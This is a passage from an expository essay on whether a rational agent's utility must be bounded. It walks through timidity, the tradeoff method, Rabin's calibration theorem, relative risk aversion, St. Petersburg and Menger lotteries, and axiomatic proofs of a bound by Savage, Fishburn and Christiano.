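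Beckstead and Thomas build this condition into their definition of timidity. In the plainer wording of their working paper, a theory is timid if, for any percentage s, however small, there are some payoff x and some probability p such that x with probability p is no worse than any other finite payoff with a probability s percent lower. An agent who maximises expected utility is timid exactly when her utility is bounded above. A bound makes her timid because, if the baseline has utility 0, some payoff has more than 99.9% of the ceiling's utility, and no other payoff can then compensate her for a 0.1% loss of probability. The same argument works for any other percentage.

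Beckstead and Thomas find it unreasonably timid to turn down a vastly better prize to avoid a 0.1% risk. The small steps are useful mainly because they bring out this intuition. It is much easier to sympathise with someone who won't stake a long life on a coin flip than with someone who won't accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it.

By the end of the story the probabilities are tiny, but the tester can avoid this by starting each swap from a sure prize, for example by offering a choice between 1,000 years for sure and a 99.9% chance of 10,000 years. An agent who maximises expected utility makes the same choice in both versions, because the factor 0.999^(n−1) cancels from both sides of the inequality above. Someone who cares especially about certainty may choose differently. If she does, no single utility function represents her preferences, as with the people who gave the common answers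 to Allais's questions.

The percentage by which each swap lowers the probability must not shrink towards zero too quickly. Suppose the first swap lowers it by 0.1%, the second by 0.05%, the third by 0.025% and so on. The probability then never falls below about 99.8% of its starting value, and an agent could accept every swap even if her utility had a ceiling only about 0.2% above her starting point.

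The test also relies on transitivity. A person might accept all 50,000 swaps and still prefer the first ticket to the last. According to Beckstead and Thomas, every theory of how to value lotteries must be timid, reckless or non-transitive, and this person's preferences are non-transitive. No utility function represents them, so she has none that could be bounded or unbounded.

### The tradeoff method

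If an agent distorts even a 50% chance, the doubling chain can still detect a ceiling but measures the utilities incorrectly. Wakker and Deneffe designed their tradeoff method to measure the utilities correctly as well. In this method, the agent compares two lotteries with the same probabilities, and the tester adjusts one of the prizes.

In Wakker and Deneffe's experiment with money, participants imagined choosing between two investments whose returns depended on an election. If candidate 1 won, the common investment would pay 80 and the new one 10, in thousands of German marks or Dutch guilders. If candidate 2 won, the common investment would pay 100 and the new one an amount Y. Each participant named the Y, called x1, that would make the two investments equally good. The experimenters then replaced the 100 with x1 and asked for a new Y, called x2, and continued up to x4.

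Let p be the probability that candidate 2 wins. Indifference in the first question means that

p × (u(x1) − u(100)) = (1 − p) × (u(80) − u(10))

In the second question, the left side becomes p × (u(x2) − u(x1)) and the right side stays the same. The step from x1 to x2 therefore adds as much utility as the step from 100 to x1, and so does every later step. The tester doesn't need to know p, and Wakker and Deneffe didn't tell the participants what it was. If a participant treats p as w(p), then w(p) also cancels, as long as it stays the same across questions.

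The 13 finance researchers in the analysis gave average answers of 215, 345, 503 and 709, and the 23 students gave average answers of 307, 540, 822 and 1,133. Both groups needed more and more money for each equal step of utility, so both had diminishing returns. But four steps can't show whether utility keeps rising without limit or reaches a bound.

Only a limited number of equal steps fit below the upper bound of a bounded utility function, so the sequence must end, whereas the square-root agent can continue indefinitely. If the agent with utility x/(1 + x) starts at 1 unit, and the two fixed payments are chosen so that each step adds 0.1 to her utility, her answers are 1.5, 2.33, 4 and 9 units. The fifth question has no answer, because another step would take her utility from 0.9 to 1, which no amount achieves.

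When an agent finds no amount large enough, the tester learns that her ceiling is at most one step above the last outcome she reached. This estimate is much closer than the doubling chain's, but the method is slower. The tester has to ask a million questions to reach an outcome a million steps above the start, whereas the doubling chain covers the same ratio with twenty coin flips.

In Wakker and Deneffe's other experiment, four people did reach a point where no answer would make them indifferent. The 54 participants imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose between two operations, and the number of years they would survive depended on the disease and the operation. The sequence began at 6 years, and the average answers of the 41 people in the final analysis were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The four could not give the last answer, x4, so Wakker and Deneffe left them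 out.

The questionnaire offered only life spans below 100 years, and Wakker and Deneffe attribute the missing answers to that limit and to the size of the steps. So although the four behaved like bounded agents, we learn only that one more step of utility would not fit into a life of that length. To find out whether their utility has a ceiling when lives can be any length, we would have to offer them longer lives.

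The experiments also show how far the standard test can mislead. Wakker and Deneffe gave 20 people from the life-span group a choice between x1 years for sure and a chance of x4 years, with 6 years otherwise. Since x1 is one utility step above 6 years and x4 is four, the indifference probability should have been 25%, rising to 50% for x2 and 75% for x3. The average answers were 54%, 70% and 88%. In the money experiment they were 36%, 56% and 79%.

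A tester who took the first answer at face value would conclude that x4 is only 1.9 times as far above 6 years in utility as x1 is, while the tradeoff answers imply that it is four times as far. Errors in this direction make utility seem to level off sooner than it does, so the tester is more likely to conclude wrongly that it has a ceiling.

Coin flips did better, though a gap remained for life spans. On average, participants considered a coin flip between x4 years and 6 years as good as 15.2 years for sure, but their tradeoff answers predicted 17.0. In the money experiment, the corresponding differences were not statistically significant. If probability weighting explains the gap for life spans, then w(½) was somewhat below one half, and the doubling chain still works with such a weight.

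### Rabin's calibration theorem

All the methods so far offer the agent larger and larger prizes. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that refusing bets over a few dollars can also imply that her utility is bounded, if she refuses them no matter how rich or poor she is.

Suppose her utility depends on her total wealth and is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. At every level of wealth W, she refuses an even chance to lose $10 or gain $11. The utility of the gain is therefore no greater than the utility of the loss:

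u(W + 11) − u(W) ≤ u(W) − u(W − 10)

Her marginal utility is the utility of one more dollar. Because u is concave, each of the 11 dollars she might gain is worth at least her marginal utility at W + 11, and each of the 10 she might lose is worth at most her marginal utility at W − 10. So 11 times her marginal utility at W + 11 is at most 10 times her marginal utility at W − 10. These wealth levels are $21 apart, so her marginal utility falls to at most 10/11 of what it was whenever she becomes $21 richer.

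This adds up quickly. If her marginal utility now is 1, the next $21 are worth at most 21 to her, the $21 after that at most 21 × 10/11, and so on. The sum of the whole infinite series is

21 / (1 − 10/11) = 231

No gain, however large, can be worth more than 231 times her current marginal utility, so her utility is bounded above.

Losses, by contrast, have a growing effect on her utility. Losing the first $21 lowers it by at least 21, losing the next $21 lowers it by at least 21 × 11/10, and so on. Losing eight such blocks, or $168, lowers it by at least 240. Since no gain can raise her utility by more than 231, she must refuse a fair coin flip that could lose her $168, however much she could win, even a trillion dollars.

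A more careful proof in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited* (Balter, Chau and Schweizer, 2022) gives a smaller loss. It uses the fact that, under concavity, losing $10 lowers utility by at most 10/11 as much as losing $11 does, so each $11 block of wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much as the block before it. Our derivation needed $21 for the same shrinkage. All further gains are worth at most 11 times the next $11. Losing k blocks lowers utility by at least 11 × (1.1^k − 1) times the value of the next $11, which exceeds that limit once 1.1^k is above 2. Eight blocks are enough, so she refuses to risk $88 whatever the gain.

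These refusals imply that the agent's utility falls at an exponentially increasing rate as losses grow. The utility function therefore has the same general shape as 1 − 2^(−x), which has an upper bound but no lower bound.

People mostly cite the theorem as an argument against expected utility as a description of behaviour, because turning down the $11 bet seems normal but refusing to risk $168 for a trillion dollars seems absurd. A tester can also use it to infer a bound. If an agent refuses the small bet at every wealth level and has a concave utility function over wealth, then that function is bounded above. If she would risk $168 for a large enough gain, at least one of those premises is false.

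The premise that the agent refuses the bet at every wealth level is strong. Gelman (2005) calls it "translation invariance" and identifies it as Rabin's key assumption. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth W refuses the bet only if (W − 10) × (W + 11) is less than W², which is true only when W is less than $110. She accepts the bet at any wealth above that, even though she is risk-averse at every wealth level and her utility has no upper bound.

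Balter and colleagues calculated what the theorem implies when the refusals cover only a limited range of wealth. If an agent refuses an even chance to lose $100 or gain $110 at every wealth level, she won't risk $1,000 at even odds for any gain. If we know only that she refuses it at every wealth up to $300,000, and she has $290,000, the theorem guarantees that she refuses the same risk for gains of up to about $2.4 million. This is still extreme caution, but it doesn't show that her utility is bounded, because it might rise linearly above $300,000.

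How people behave over such a range is an empirical question, but Cox and Sadiraj (2008) complain in *Risky Decisions in the Large and in the Small* that much of the discussion of Rabin's theorem has involved no credible observations of behaviour. They report experiments meant to supply some. Dropping expected utility would not by itself remove the problem, because Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to many rival theories.

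Another reply is that people may not evaluate final wealth at all. Cox and Sadiraj distinguish between models in which utility depends on final wealth, on income (the amount gained or lost), or on both income and initial wealth. According to Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, they reply to Rabin that the problem lies with the utility of wealth, not the utility of income.

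The derivation above got from one $21 block to the next by using a refusal at a higher level of wealth. If utility depends only on income, that refusal involves the same three outcomes as before: losing $10, no change and gaining $11. It adds no information about larger gains. For example, suppose each dollar gained adds 1 to an agent's utility and each dollar lost subtracts 1.2. Losing $10 lowers her utility by 12 and gaining $11 raises it by 11, so she refuses the small bet however rich she is. Her utility is concave but has no ceiling, and she will accept a coin flip between losing $168 and gaining any amount above $201.60.

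## What a finite set of choices can and cannot show

Rabin's argument derives a ceiling on utility from infinitely many refusals, one at each level of wealth. A tester sees only finitely many choices, and these can't establish by themselves whether an agent's utility is bounded, because they give no information about the utility of outcomes beyond the ones tested.

### Why the same answers fit both kinds of function

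Suppose an agent has made a thousand choices between lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and an unbounded utility function u fits all of them. In other words, she never chose a lottery with a lower expected utility than the one she turned down. The lotteries contain finitely many outcomes in total, so one of these outcomes has the highest utility, which we call M. We can now define a second function v. For every outcome with a utility of M or less, v is the same as u. For every better outcome,

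v(X) = M + (u(X) − M) / (1 + u(X) − M)

The fraction is always less than 1, so v never exceeds M + 1. But v gives every tested outcome the same utility as u, so every tested lottery has the same expected utility under both functions, and v fits the thousand choices just as well. It also ranks all sure outcomes in the same order as u, because the fraction rises with u(X). If u has no lower bound, we can compress the utilities below the worst tested outcome in the same way.

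We can also go in the other direction. Suppose a bounded function u fits the choices, S is the smallest number that no outcome's utility exceeds, and there is no best outcome. For outcomes better than all the tested ones, let

v(X) = M + (u(X) − M) / (S − u(X))

As u(X) approaches S, the denominator approaches zero, so v rises without limit. The tested outcomes again keep their utilities, so v fits every choice that u fits. This construction fails if there is a best outcome, since no other outcome can have a higher utility.

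Assuming that the agent is risk-averse doesn't help, since both bounded and unbounded utility functions can have diminishing returns. If her marginal utility per dollar is s at the highest sum tested, a further d dollars might add s × d/(1 + d) or s × ln(1 + d) to her utility. Both curves start with slope s and get steadily flatter, but only the first is bounded.

### What acceptances and refusals establish

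The difficulty comes from the logical form of the two claims. If utility is bounded above, there is *some* positive probability p at which the agent refuses *every* prize X. If it is unbounded above, then for *every* positive p there is *some* X she accepts.

No finite set of choices can prove that an agent's utility is bounded or that it is unbounded. An agent who refuses a thousand prizes at a probability of one in a million might still accept a prize she hasn't been offered. If she accepts a prize at that probability, her utility could still be bounded, because she might refuse every prize at one in a billion.

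We can learn more about how high a ceiling would have to be. Suppose the agent accepts a chance p of X, otherwise A, instead of B for sure. Her indifference probability for X is then at most p, so the utility gap between A and X is at least 1/p times the gap between A and B. The whole range of her utility must be at least as large as the gap between A and X. Her choice also refutes any claim that her probability floor is higher than p. If she refuses, we learn only that the gap between A and X is at most 1/p times the gap between A and B, which puts no limit on the utility of better prizes.

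For example, let A be immediate death and B one more year of healthy life, with utilities 0 and 1. The agent gives three answers:

| Offer instead of one sure year | Answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 100 years | Accepts | 100 years have a utility of at least 10 |
| 2% chance of 10,000 years | Accepts | 10,000 years have a utility of at least 50 |
| 1% chance of 1,000,000 years | Refuses | 1,000,000 years have a utility of at most 100 |

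Any ceiling on her utility must be at least 50, and her probability floor is at most 2%. The second answer disproves the claim that she would never accept less than a 5% chance of anything.

Her refusal doesn't show that her ceiling is at most 100. Suppose the three lifespans have utilities of 10, 60 and 80. If the utility of longer lives approaches 81 without reaching it, her floor is 1/81, or about 1.2%. If instead each further doubling of her lifespan adds 2, she has no ceiling, and she would accept a 1% chance of any lifespan over about a billion years.

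Offering her a 1% chance of a trillion years would distinguish between these two possibilities, but not between bounded and unbounded utility in general. If she accepts, her utility might still be bounded, with a ceiling of 1,000. If she refuses, her utility might still be unbounded but grow by only 0.5 with each doubling, which would give a trillion years a utility of about 90.

### What would reveal a bound

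To find a bound, the tester has to know or assume something that isn't in the record of choices.

If the tester knows which outcome is best, the agent's indifference probability for that outcome is her probability floor. Levy (2024), in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, puts the total wealth of the world at about $10^15. If we treat owning all of it as the best monetary outcome, everyone's utility for money is bounded, even that of someone who values each dollar exactly as much as the last. The bound exists because wealth is limited, and the agent's preferences determine only how high it is.

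Alternatively, the agent might give a general answer, such as "I would refuse that chance of any prize, however good". Levy gives an example with money, a choice between $100 million for sure and a one-in-a-million chance of a blank cheque. Anyone who turns down the cheque turns down that chance of every sum she could have written on it. If she maximises expected utility, no sum of money can raise her utility by more than a million times as much as $100 million would.

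Levy expects very few people to gamble on the cheque. However, a refusal reveals a bound only if the person believes the cheque would be honoured for any amount. If the choice is hypothetical, she must also predict her own behaviour correctly, which people don't always do even for modest sums. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, had 93 people make the same ten choices between lotteries twice, first with imaginary prizes of up to $77 and then for cash. With real money, 44 became more cautious and only 7 became less so. A sincere statement about all possible prizes requires far more self-knowledge than these choices did.

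The tester could also assume that the agent's behaviour is regular, as Rabin's theorem does. The tester can observe refusals of the small bet at only a few levels of wealth and has to assume that the agent would refuse it at the others.

Sometimes we can inspect the rule an agent uses to choose. Suppose a foundation's written policy is to fund the project with the highest expected score, where the score is the number of people helped, capped at ten million. We can see that the score is bounded without observing any of the foundation's grants. We still have to assume that the foundation would follow the policy in extreme cases, rather than rewrite it if a project might help a billion people.

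Economists instead usually assume a particular formula for the utility function, estimate its parameters from ordinary choices, and work out what the formula implies about extreme outcomes.

### Constant relative risk aversion

The most common formulas assume constant relative risk aversion. An agent's coefficient of relative risk aversion is roughly the percentage by which her marginal utility falls when her wealth rises by 1%. In symbols, it is −x × u''(x)/u'(x), where x is her wealth, u' is her marginal utility and u'' is the rate at which marginal utility changes. If the coefficient is r at every level of wealth, her utility function is x^(1−r)/(1 − r), or ln x if r is 1.

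Utility is bounded above if r is greater than 1 and unbounded above otherwise. To see why, suppose her wealth keeps doubling. Each doubling adds twice as many dollars as the one before, but each dollar is worth only 2^(−r) times as much, so the doubling adds 2^(1−r) times as much utility as the previous one. If r is 2, each doubling adds half as much utility as the last, so the total can't exceed a fixed limit. If r is 1, every doubling adds the same amount, and if r is 0.5, each adds about 1.4 times as much as the last, so in both cases the total grows without limit.

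The pattern reverses as wealth falls towards zero. If r is 2, each halving of her wealth lowers her utility by twice as much as the previous halving, so utility has no lower bound. If r is 0.5, each halving lowers it by less than the previous one, and the total loss is limited.

| Coefficient r | Utility function | As wealth grows | As wealth falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2√x | Rises without limit | Approaches 0 |
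| 1 | ln x | Rises without limit | Falls without limit |
| 2 | −1/x | Approaches 0 | Falls without limit |

No function in this family is bounded on both sides, and logarithmic utility is bounded on neither.

If we accept the formula, we only need to know whether r is greater than 1, but most of the evidence puts it close to 1. Levy argues that r must be between 0.75 and 1.15, based on two choices about a person's total wealth. A person with r below 0.75 would give up $10 million for a 1% chance of owning everything in the world and a 99% chance of having $1. A person with r above 1.15 would rather have $1 for sure than an even chance of owning everything in the world or having one cent. Levy thinks that few people, if any, would make either choice. Even if that is right, r could be on either side of 1. The published estimates that Levy lists also fall on both sides, including an average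 of 0.14 from an experiment, a range of 1.2 to 1.8 for the United States, and a value of 3 based on economic disasters.

People whose values of r are close to 1 make nearly the same choices between ordinary gambles. Suppose a person has an even chance of ending up with $50,000 or $100,000. The sure amount that she considers equally good is $70,923 if r is 0.95, $70,711 if r is 1 and $70,499 if r is 1.05. Only the last of these utility functions has an upper bound, but the sure amount is only about $200 less than when r is 1.

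Even an exact estimate of r would apply only to the range of wealth in which we measured it. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2026), in *Bounding risk aversion*, see no general reason to assume that people's relative risk aversion is the same at every level of income, and their method does not assume it. The method uses choices in which people divide a budget between assets that pay out in different circumstances, and finds the narrowest range of coefficients that can explain those choices. If the range has zero width, a constant coefficient fits the data. But the method compares marginal utility only at amounts that people chose, so other functions fit too, and their coefficients can change in any way beyond the largest of those amounts.

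In *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions*, Suen (2009) uses this freedom to solve a technical problem. Macroeconomists like to use constant relative risk aversion, but the standard mathematics for planning over many periods requires a bounded utility function. Suen constructs bounded functions whose coefficient of relative risk aversion is constant except when consumption is very small or very large. For coefficients of 1 or more, for example, he changes the function only below some level of consumption, which can be as close to zero as one likes.

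The same construction works for large fortunes. Suppose an agent's coefficient of relative risk aversion is 0.5 for wealth up to $10^15 and 2 beyond that. Her utility is 2√x up to $10^15, where it reaches about 63 million. Wealth beyond that point can add at most about 32 million more, so her utility is bounded. Yet she makes the same choices as an agent with unbounded square-root utility in every gamble that the world's total wealth could pay for.

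### Arrow's argument about the extremes

So far we have used assumptions about relative risk aversion to find out whether utility is bounded. Kenneth Arrow reasoned in the opposite direction, from bounded utility to relative risk aversion. In 1965 he hypothesised that relative risk aversion increases with wealth, and *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (Arrow and Priebsch, 2014) closely connects this hypothesis with utility being bounded above and below.

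If utility is bounded above, relative risk aversion can't stay at or below 1 as wealth grows. Suppose it did stay there above some level of wealth. From that level on, doubling a person's wealth would cut her marginal utility by at most half. Each doubling would then add at least as much utility as the one before, so utility would exceed any bound.

If utility is bounded below, relative risk aversion can't stay at or above 1 all the way down to zero wealth. If it were at least 1 at every level of wealth below some point, each further halving of wealth would lower utility by at least as much as the previous one, and the total loss would eventually exceed any bound.

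An agent whose utility is bounded on both sides must therefore have lower relative risk aversion at some very small levels of wealth than at some very large ones. For example, the utility function x/(1 + x) has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2x/(1 + x), which starts at 0, passes 1 when x is 1 and approaches 2 as x grows. For other bounded functions, the coefficient need not rise steadily, and it could fall over the range that a tester observes.

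We cannot infer that utility is bounded just because relative risk aversion rises with wealth. If it rises from 0.2 at low wealth to 0.8 at high wealth and never goes higher, utility is unbounded above.

A coefficient that stays above 1 for all large fortunes does not guarantee that utility has an upper bound. Suen states that it does, but ln(ln x) is a counterexample. Its coefficient is 1 + 1/ln x, which is greater than 1 at every x above 1, but the function rises without limit. The function −1/ln x has a coefficient of 1 + 2/ln x and always stays below zero. At a wealth of $1 million, the coefficients are 1.07 for the unbounded function and 1.14 for the bounded one, and both approach 1 as wealth grows. To guarantee an upper bound, the coefficient has to stay above some fixed number greater than 1, such as 1.01.

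### A ceiling that comes from the formula

Holt and Laury found that relative risk aversion rises with the size of the prizes. In their experiment, people made ten choices between a safe lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both lotteries and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payout would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one.

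The experimenters then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. When the money was real, people became more cautious as the prizes grew. They chose the safe lottery an average of about 5 times at the original stakes, 6.0 with prizes 20 times as large, 6.8 with prizes 50 times as large and 7.2 with prizes 90 times as large. When the larger prizes were hypothetical, the average stayed at about 5. Under constant relative risk aversion for these payments, the larger real prizes would not have changed people's choices, because multiplying the prizes would multiply every utility by the same number.

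To describe this pattern, Holt and Laury used a formula known as the expo-power function:

U(x) = (1 − exp(−a × x^(1−r))) / a

Here x is the prize, and the coefficient of relative risk aversion is r + a(1 − r)x^(1−r). If r is between 0 and 1 and a is positive, relative risk aversion rises with the prize. As a approaches zero, relative risk aversion becomes constant. With the estimated values of 0.269 for r and 0.029 for a, the formula fitted most of the average choices closely.

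When r is below 1 and a is positive, the exponential term shrinks towards zero as x grows, so U never exceeds 1/a. Holt and Laury's estimate of a gives a ceiling of about 34.5 and is more than eleven times its standard error. If we assume the formula is correct, the data leave almost no doubt that utility is bounded above.

But the largest prize in the experiment was $346.50, and the formula already gives it 88% of the ceiling's utility. We could keep the formula up to that prize and then switch to a logarithmic curve with the same slope at that point. The new function would predict the same choices in every lottery that Holt and Laury used, and it would have no ceiling. Their data support rising risk aversion between a few dollars and a few hundred, but the ceiling comes from assuming that the formula holds for all larger prizes.

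There is good reason to doubt that it does. The formula gives a relative risk aversion of 0.33 for a prize of $3.85 and 1.8 for $346.50, both unremarkable, but about 516 for a prize of $1 million. At that point, making the prize 1% larger would cut the value of an extra dollar by more than 99%.

Cox and Sadiraj work out a consequence that is much easier to test. With Holt and Laury's estimates, the utility of $77 is slightly more than half of the upper bound. Someone with this utility function would therefore choose a sure $77 over an even chance of any larger sum or nothing. If a person prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a sure $77, this utility function can't describe her preferences. Cox and Sadiraj also report that researchers fitted data from a 2005 follow-up experiment with both the expo-power formula and a constant coefficient of 0.76. The constant coefficient implies that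 utility has no upper bound.

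## Lotteries with infinitely many prizes

Every lottery so far has had finitely many outcomes, and the four axioms allow utility to be unbounded for such lotteries. Some of the best-known arguments for a bound use lotteries with infinitely many prizes.

The oldest lottery with infinitely many prizes is the St. Petersburg lottery, which Nicolas Bernoulli invented in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the player wins 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses. She has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. Each prize adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. Someone who valued every dollar equally would prefer a ticket to any sure sum, but people will pay very little for one. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer wrote that no reasonable man would pay 20 ducats for a version with prizes half as large.

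### What refusing to pay much shows

Suppose an agent with no other wealth prefers $20 for sure to a ticket. We set her utility for $1 at 0. If she ranks the ticket by its expected utility, then

u(2)/2 + u(4)/4 + u(8)/8 + … ≤ u(20)

An infinite series of positive numbers can have a finite sum only if its terms shrink towards zero. The ratio of u(2^n) to 2^n, which is the average utility per dollar of the prize, must therefore approach zero as n grows. So her utility can't be linear in money. It must have a form of diminishing returns, but it doesn't have to be bounded.

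The table shows how four agents with no other wealth value the ticket.

| Utility of x dollars | Expected utility of the ticket | Sure sum exactly as good | Bounded above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Infinite | None | No |
| √x | 2.41 | $5.83 | No |
| ln x | 1.39 | $4.00 | No |
| x/(1 + x) | 0.76 | $3.25 | Yes |

The logarithmic agent's expected utility is the sum of n × ln 2 / 2^n over all n, which equals 2 ln 2, the utility of $4. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, proposed this function in 1738, and Cramer had already suggested the square root. Both functions are unbounded, and both explain why people pay so little. The bounded agent's price is only 75 cents below the logarithmic agent's.

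A low price for the ticket may not even show diminishing returns to money. Yukalov (2021) notes in *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* that no casino has unlimited resources. If the seller can pay at most $10^15, roughly the wealth of the world, the ticket is worth about $51 to someone who values every dollar equally. Experimenters avoid this problem by limiting the number of tosses.

Cramer also considered a bounded utility function, which according to *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* was linear up to 2^24 (about 16.8 million) and flat after that. Each of our first 24 prizes adds 1 to the expected utility and the rest add 1 in total, so the ticket is worth 25. With Cramer's smaller prizes it is worth 13. We can infer little about the ceiling from the ticket's price, because doubling the ceiling adds only 1 to the value of our ticket.

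### Menger's stronger lottery

The mathematician Karl Menger saw that the functions proposed by Cramer and Bernoulli worked only for the original prizes, and that the problem returns if the prizes grow fast enough. In Yukalov's example for the logarithmic agent, the nth prize is e^(2^n) dollars, which has a utility of 2^n. The first three prizes are about $7, $55 and $2,981, and the sixth is about $6 × 10^27. Each prize again adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

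The same method works for any utility function that is unbounded above. Let the baseline A have utility 0. For every n, there is some outcome X(n) with a utility of at least 2^n. Let L be the lottery that gives X(n) with probability 1/2^n. If we replace every prize after the kth with A, the resulting lottery has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of at least k. L should be at least as good as this lottery, since it gives something better wherever the two differ. For any sure prize, we can choose k to be greater than its utility, so L is better than that prize.

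If for every lottery there is a sure prize that an agent considers at least as good, she can't value L in this way. Either her utility is bounded above, so the prizes in L don't exist, or she breaks one of the other assumptions.

L is also better than every prize it could pay. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that adding infinitely good outcomes would not give L a fair price. An agent called Lin might value every dollar equally and have something worth more to her than any finite sum, such as true love. The original St. Petersburg ticket is certain to pay a finite sum, so she should not swap true love for it. Every possible payment for the ticket is therefore either too small or too large.

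Accounts differ on what Menger concluded. Yukalov reports that Menger considered an upper limit on utility the only solution. According to *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, Menger discussed bounded utility but was not satisfied with it and conjectured instead that people underestimate small probabilities.

### Deriving a bound from the axioms

We can also use Menger's lottery to prove that utility must be bounded, if we extend the axioms to infinite lotteries. Suppose an agent's preferences over all lotteries with countably many outcomes (outcomes we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on) satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. We also assume *dominance*: replacing any of a lottery's prizes, even infinitely many, with prizes that are at least as good does not make the lottery worse.

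Suppose her utility is unbounded above. Let A have utility 0 and B have utility 1, let L be Menger's lottery, and let L(k) be the version that gives A instead of every prize after the kth. The proof has four steps:

1. By dominance, L is at least as good as L(k) for every k. In particular, L is at least as good as L(2), which has an expected utility of at least 2 and is therefore better than B.
2. Since L is better than B and B is better than A, continuity requires some positive probability p such that a chance p of L, otherwise A, is worse than B.
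3. By independence and step 1, a chance p of L, otherwise A, is at least as good as a chance p of L(k), otherwise A.
4. The second of these lotteries has an expected utility of at least p × k. When k is greater than 1/p, this exceeds 1, so a chance p of L is better than B. That contradicts step 2.

For example, if p is one in a million, L(1,000,001) is enough for the contradiction. So her utility must be bounded above. The same proof with outcomes whose utilities are −2^n or lower shows that it must also be bounded below.

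The proof uses dominance in Step 1. Independence can't replace it, because the two lotteries differ in infinitely many prizes. Without dominance, an agent could satisfy the four axioms over all countable lotteries and treat L as worth 5, even though its first six prizes alone are worth at least 6. The four axioms don't require the value she assigns to an infinite lottery to be connected to the values of its prizes.

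### Doing without continuity

The proof also relies on continuity, which some philosophers reject. Russell and Isaacs think decision theorists assume it mainly because it simplifies the mathematics. They replace it with an axiom called Countable Independence. Suppose we divide two lotteries into matching parts with the same probabilities. There can be infinitely many parts, and each can itself be a lottery. Under the axiom, if every part of the second lottery is at least as good as the matching part of the first, the second lottery is at least as good overall. If some part with positive probability is also better, the second lottery is better.

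Countable Independence implies that no lottery can be better than all its prizes. Suppose a lottery were. It is a mixture of its prizes, but it can also be treated as a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself. Each copy is better than the matching prize, so by Countable Independence the lottery would be better than itself, which is impossible.

Russell and Isaacs defend the axiom with a story about what happens to Lin when she breaks it. Lin has a St. Petersburg ticket, and someone in Long Beach offers to swap it for another one, decided by a different coin, and add $100. The journey costs $50, so she expects to come out ahead and goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, still undecided, is worth more to her than $116 or any other finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had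 won, so she was certain to be better off staying at home.

Foreseeing this does not always help her. In another version, the owner of the second ticket will visit Lin, reveal what Lin's ticket has won, and then offer to exchange tickets if she pays $100. She knows that she will accept, because her ticket will then be worth only a finite sum. But the tickets are equivalent now, so she would rather pay $50 to avoid the meeting than $100 for the exchange. She pays the $50, although she could have met the owner and refused the exchange.

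Lin might be able to choose a plan and stick to it. MichaelStJules (2022), in *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, compares her to a stranded traveller whose driver will rescue him only if he will pay on arrival. The traveller does best if he can commit to paying, although once he reaches town he would rather keep the money. If agents sometimes need such commitments anyway, needing one for St. Petersburg lotteries may not count decisively against unbounded utility. MichaelStJules still considers bounded utility safer and cleaner. Russell and Isaacs reject the plan because Lin would have to follow decision theory when choosing it and ignore the theory afterwards.

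Countable Independence implies that every doubling chain must end, including chains in which each outcome is more than twice as good as the last. This is slightly weaker than bounded utility, because Countable Independence allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another, like heaven compared with a pleasant afternoon. To conclude that an agent has a bounded utility function, we also need continuity.

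### Savage's axiom P7

Savage's theory leads to a bound without taking probabilities as given. The agent chooses between acts, which assign an outcome to every state of the world, and her probabilities and utilities come from her preferences over acts. Savage's seventh axiom, P7, concerns acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. If act f is at least as good as each outcome that act g could produce, then f must be at least as good as g. Likewise, if each of those outcomes is at least as good as f, then g must be at least as good as f. The same holds when we consider only the states in which some event occurs.

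Fishburn showed that Savage's axioms imply bounded utility. We can see why by turning Menger's lottery into an act. Let the act f give X(1) if one event occurs, X(2) if another does, and so on, where the nth event has probability 1/2^n. P7 implies that f is at least as good as the act that gives A instead of every prize after the kth, because every replaced prize is better than A. As before, this makes f better than every sure outcome.

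Now we change one prize in f, giving X(2) instead of X(1) if the first event occurs. We can choose the prizes so that X(2) is better than X(1), which makes the new act better than f because the two acts are the same in every other event. But f is better than each outcome the new act could produce, so by P7 f is at least as good as the new act. This is a contradiction, so the prizes in f can't all exist.

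Savage did not notice at first that his axioms imply bounded utility. In the 1954 edition of his book, he thought bounded utility was a reasonable extra assumption but worried that it would be mathematically awkward in practice. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* points out that he recognised the bound only in a footnote to the second edition, in 1972. An agent could likewise accept Savage's axioms one by one without realising that together they rule out unbounded utility.

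### Christiano's impossibility results

The computer scientist Paul Christiano has given proofs that don't assume a utility function. The simplest assumes only that the agent has an endless doubling chain, never prefers a lottery to itself, and satisfies the strict form of Countable Independence. It doesn't require preferences to be complete or transitive.

Let A be the baseline and X(1), X(2), X(3) and so on the outcomes in the chain, chosen so that the agent strictly prefers each coin flip to the sure outcome before it. Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of A, a 1/4 chance of X(1), a 1/8 chance of X(2) and so on. We can divide it into parts in two ways:

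| Probability of this part | Divided into sure outcomes | Divided into coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | A | A or X(1) |
| 1/4 | X(1) | A or X(2) |
| 1/8 | X(2) | A or X(3) |
| 1/16 | X(3) | A or X(4) |
| … | … | … |

The coin flips give A a total probability of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2. They give X(1) a probability of 1/4, X(2) a probability of 1/8, and so on. Both columns therefore describe the same lottery. But the agent prefers each coin flip to the sure outcome beside it, so it must prefer the lottery to itself.

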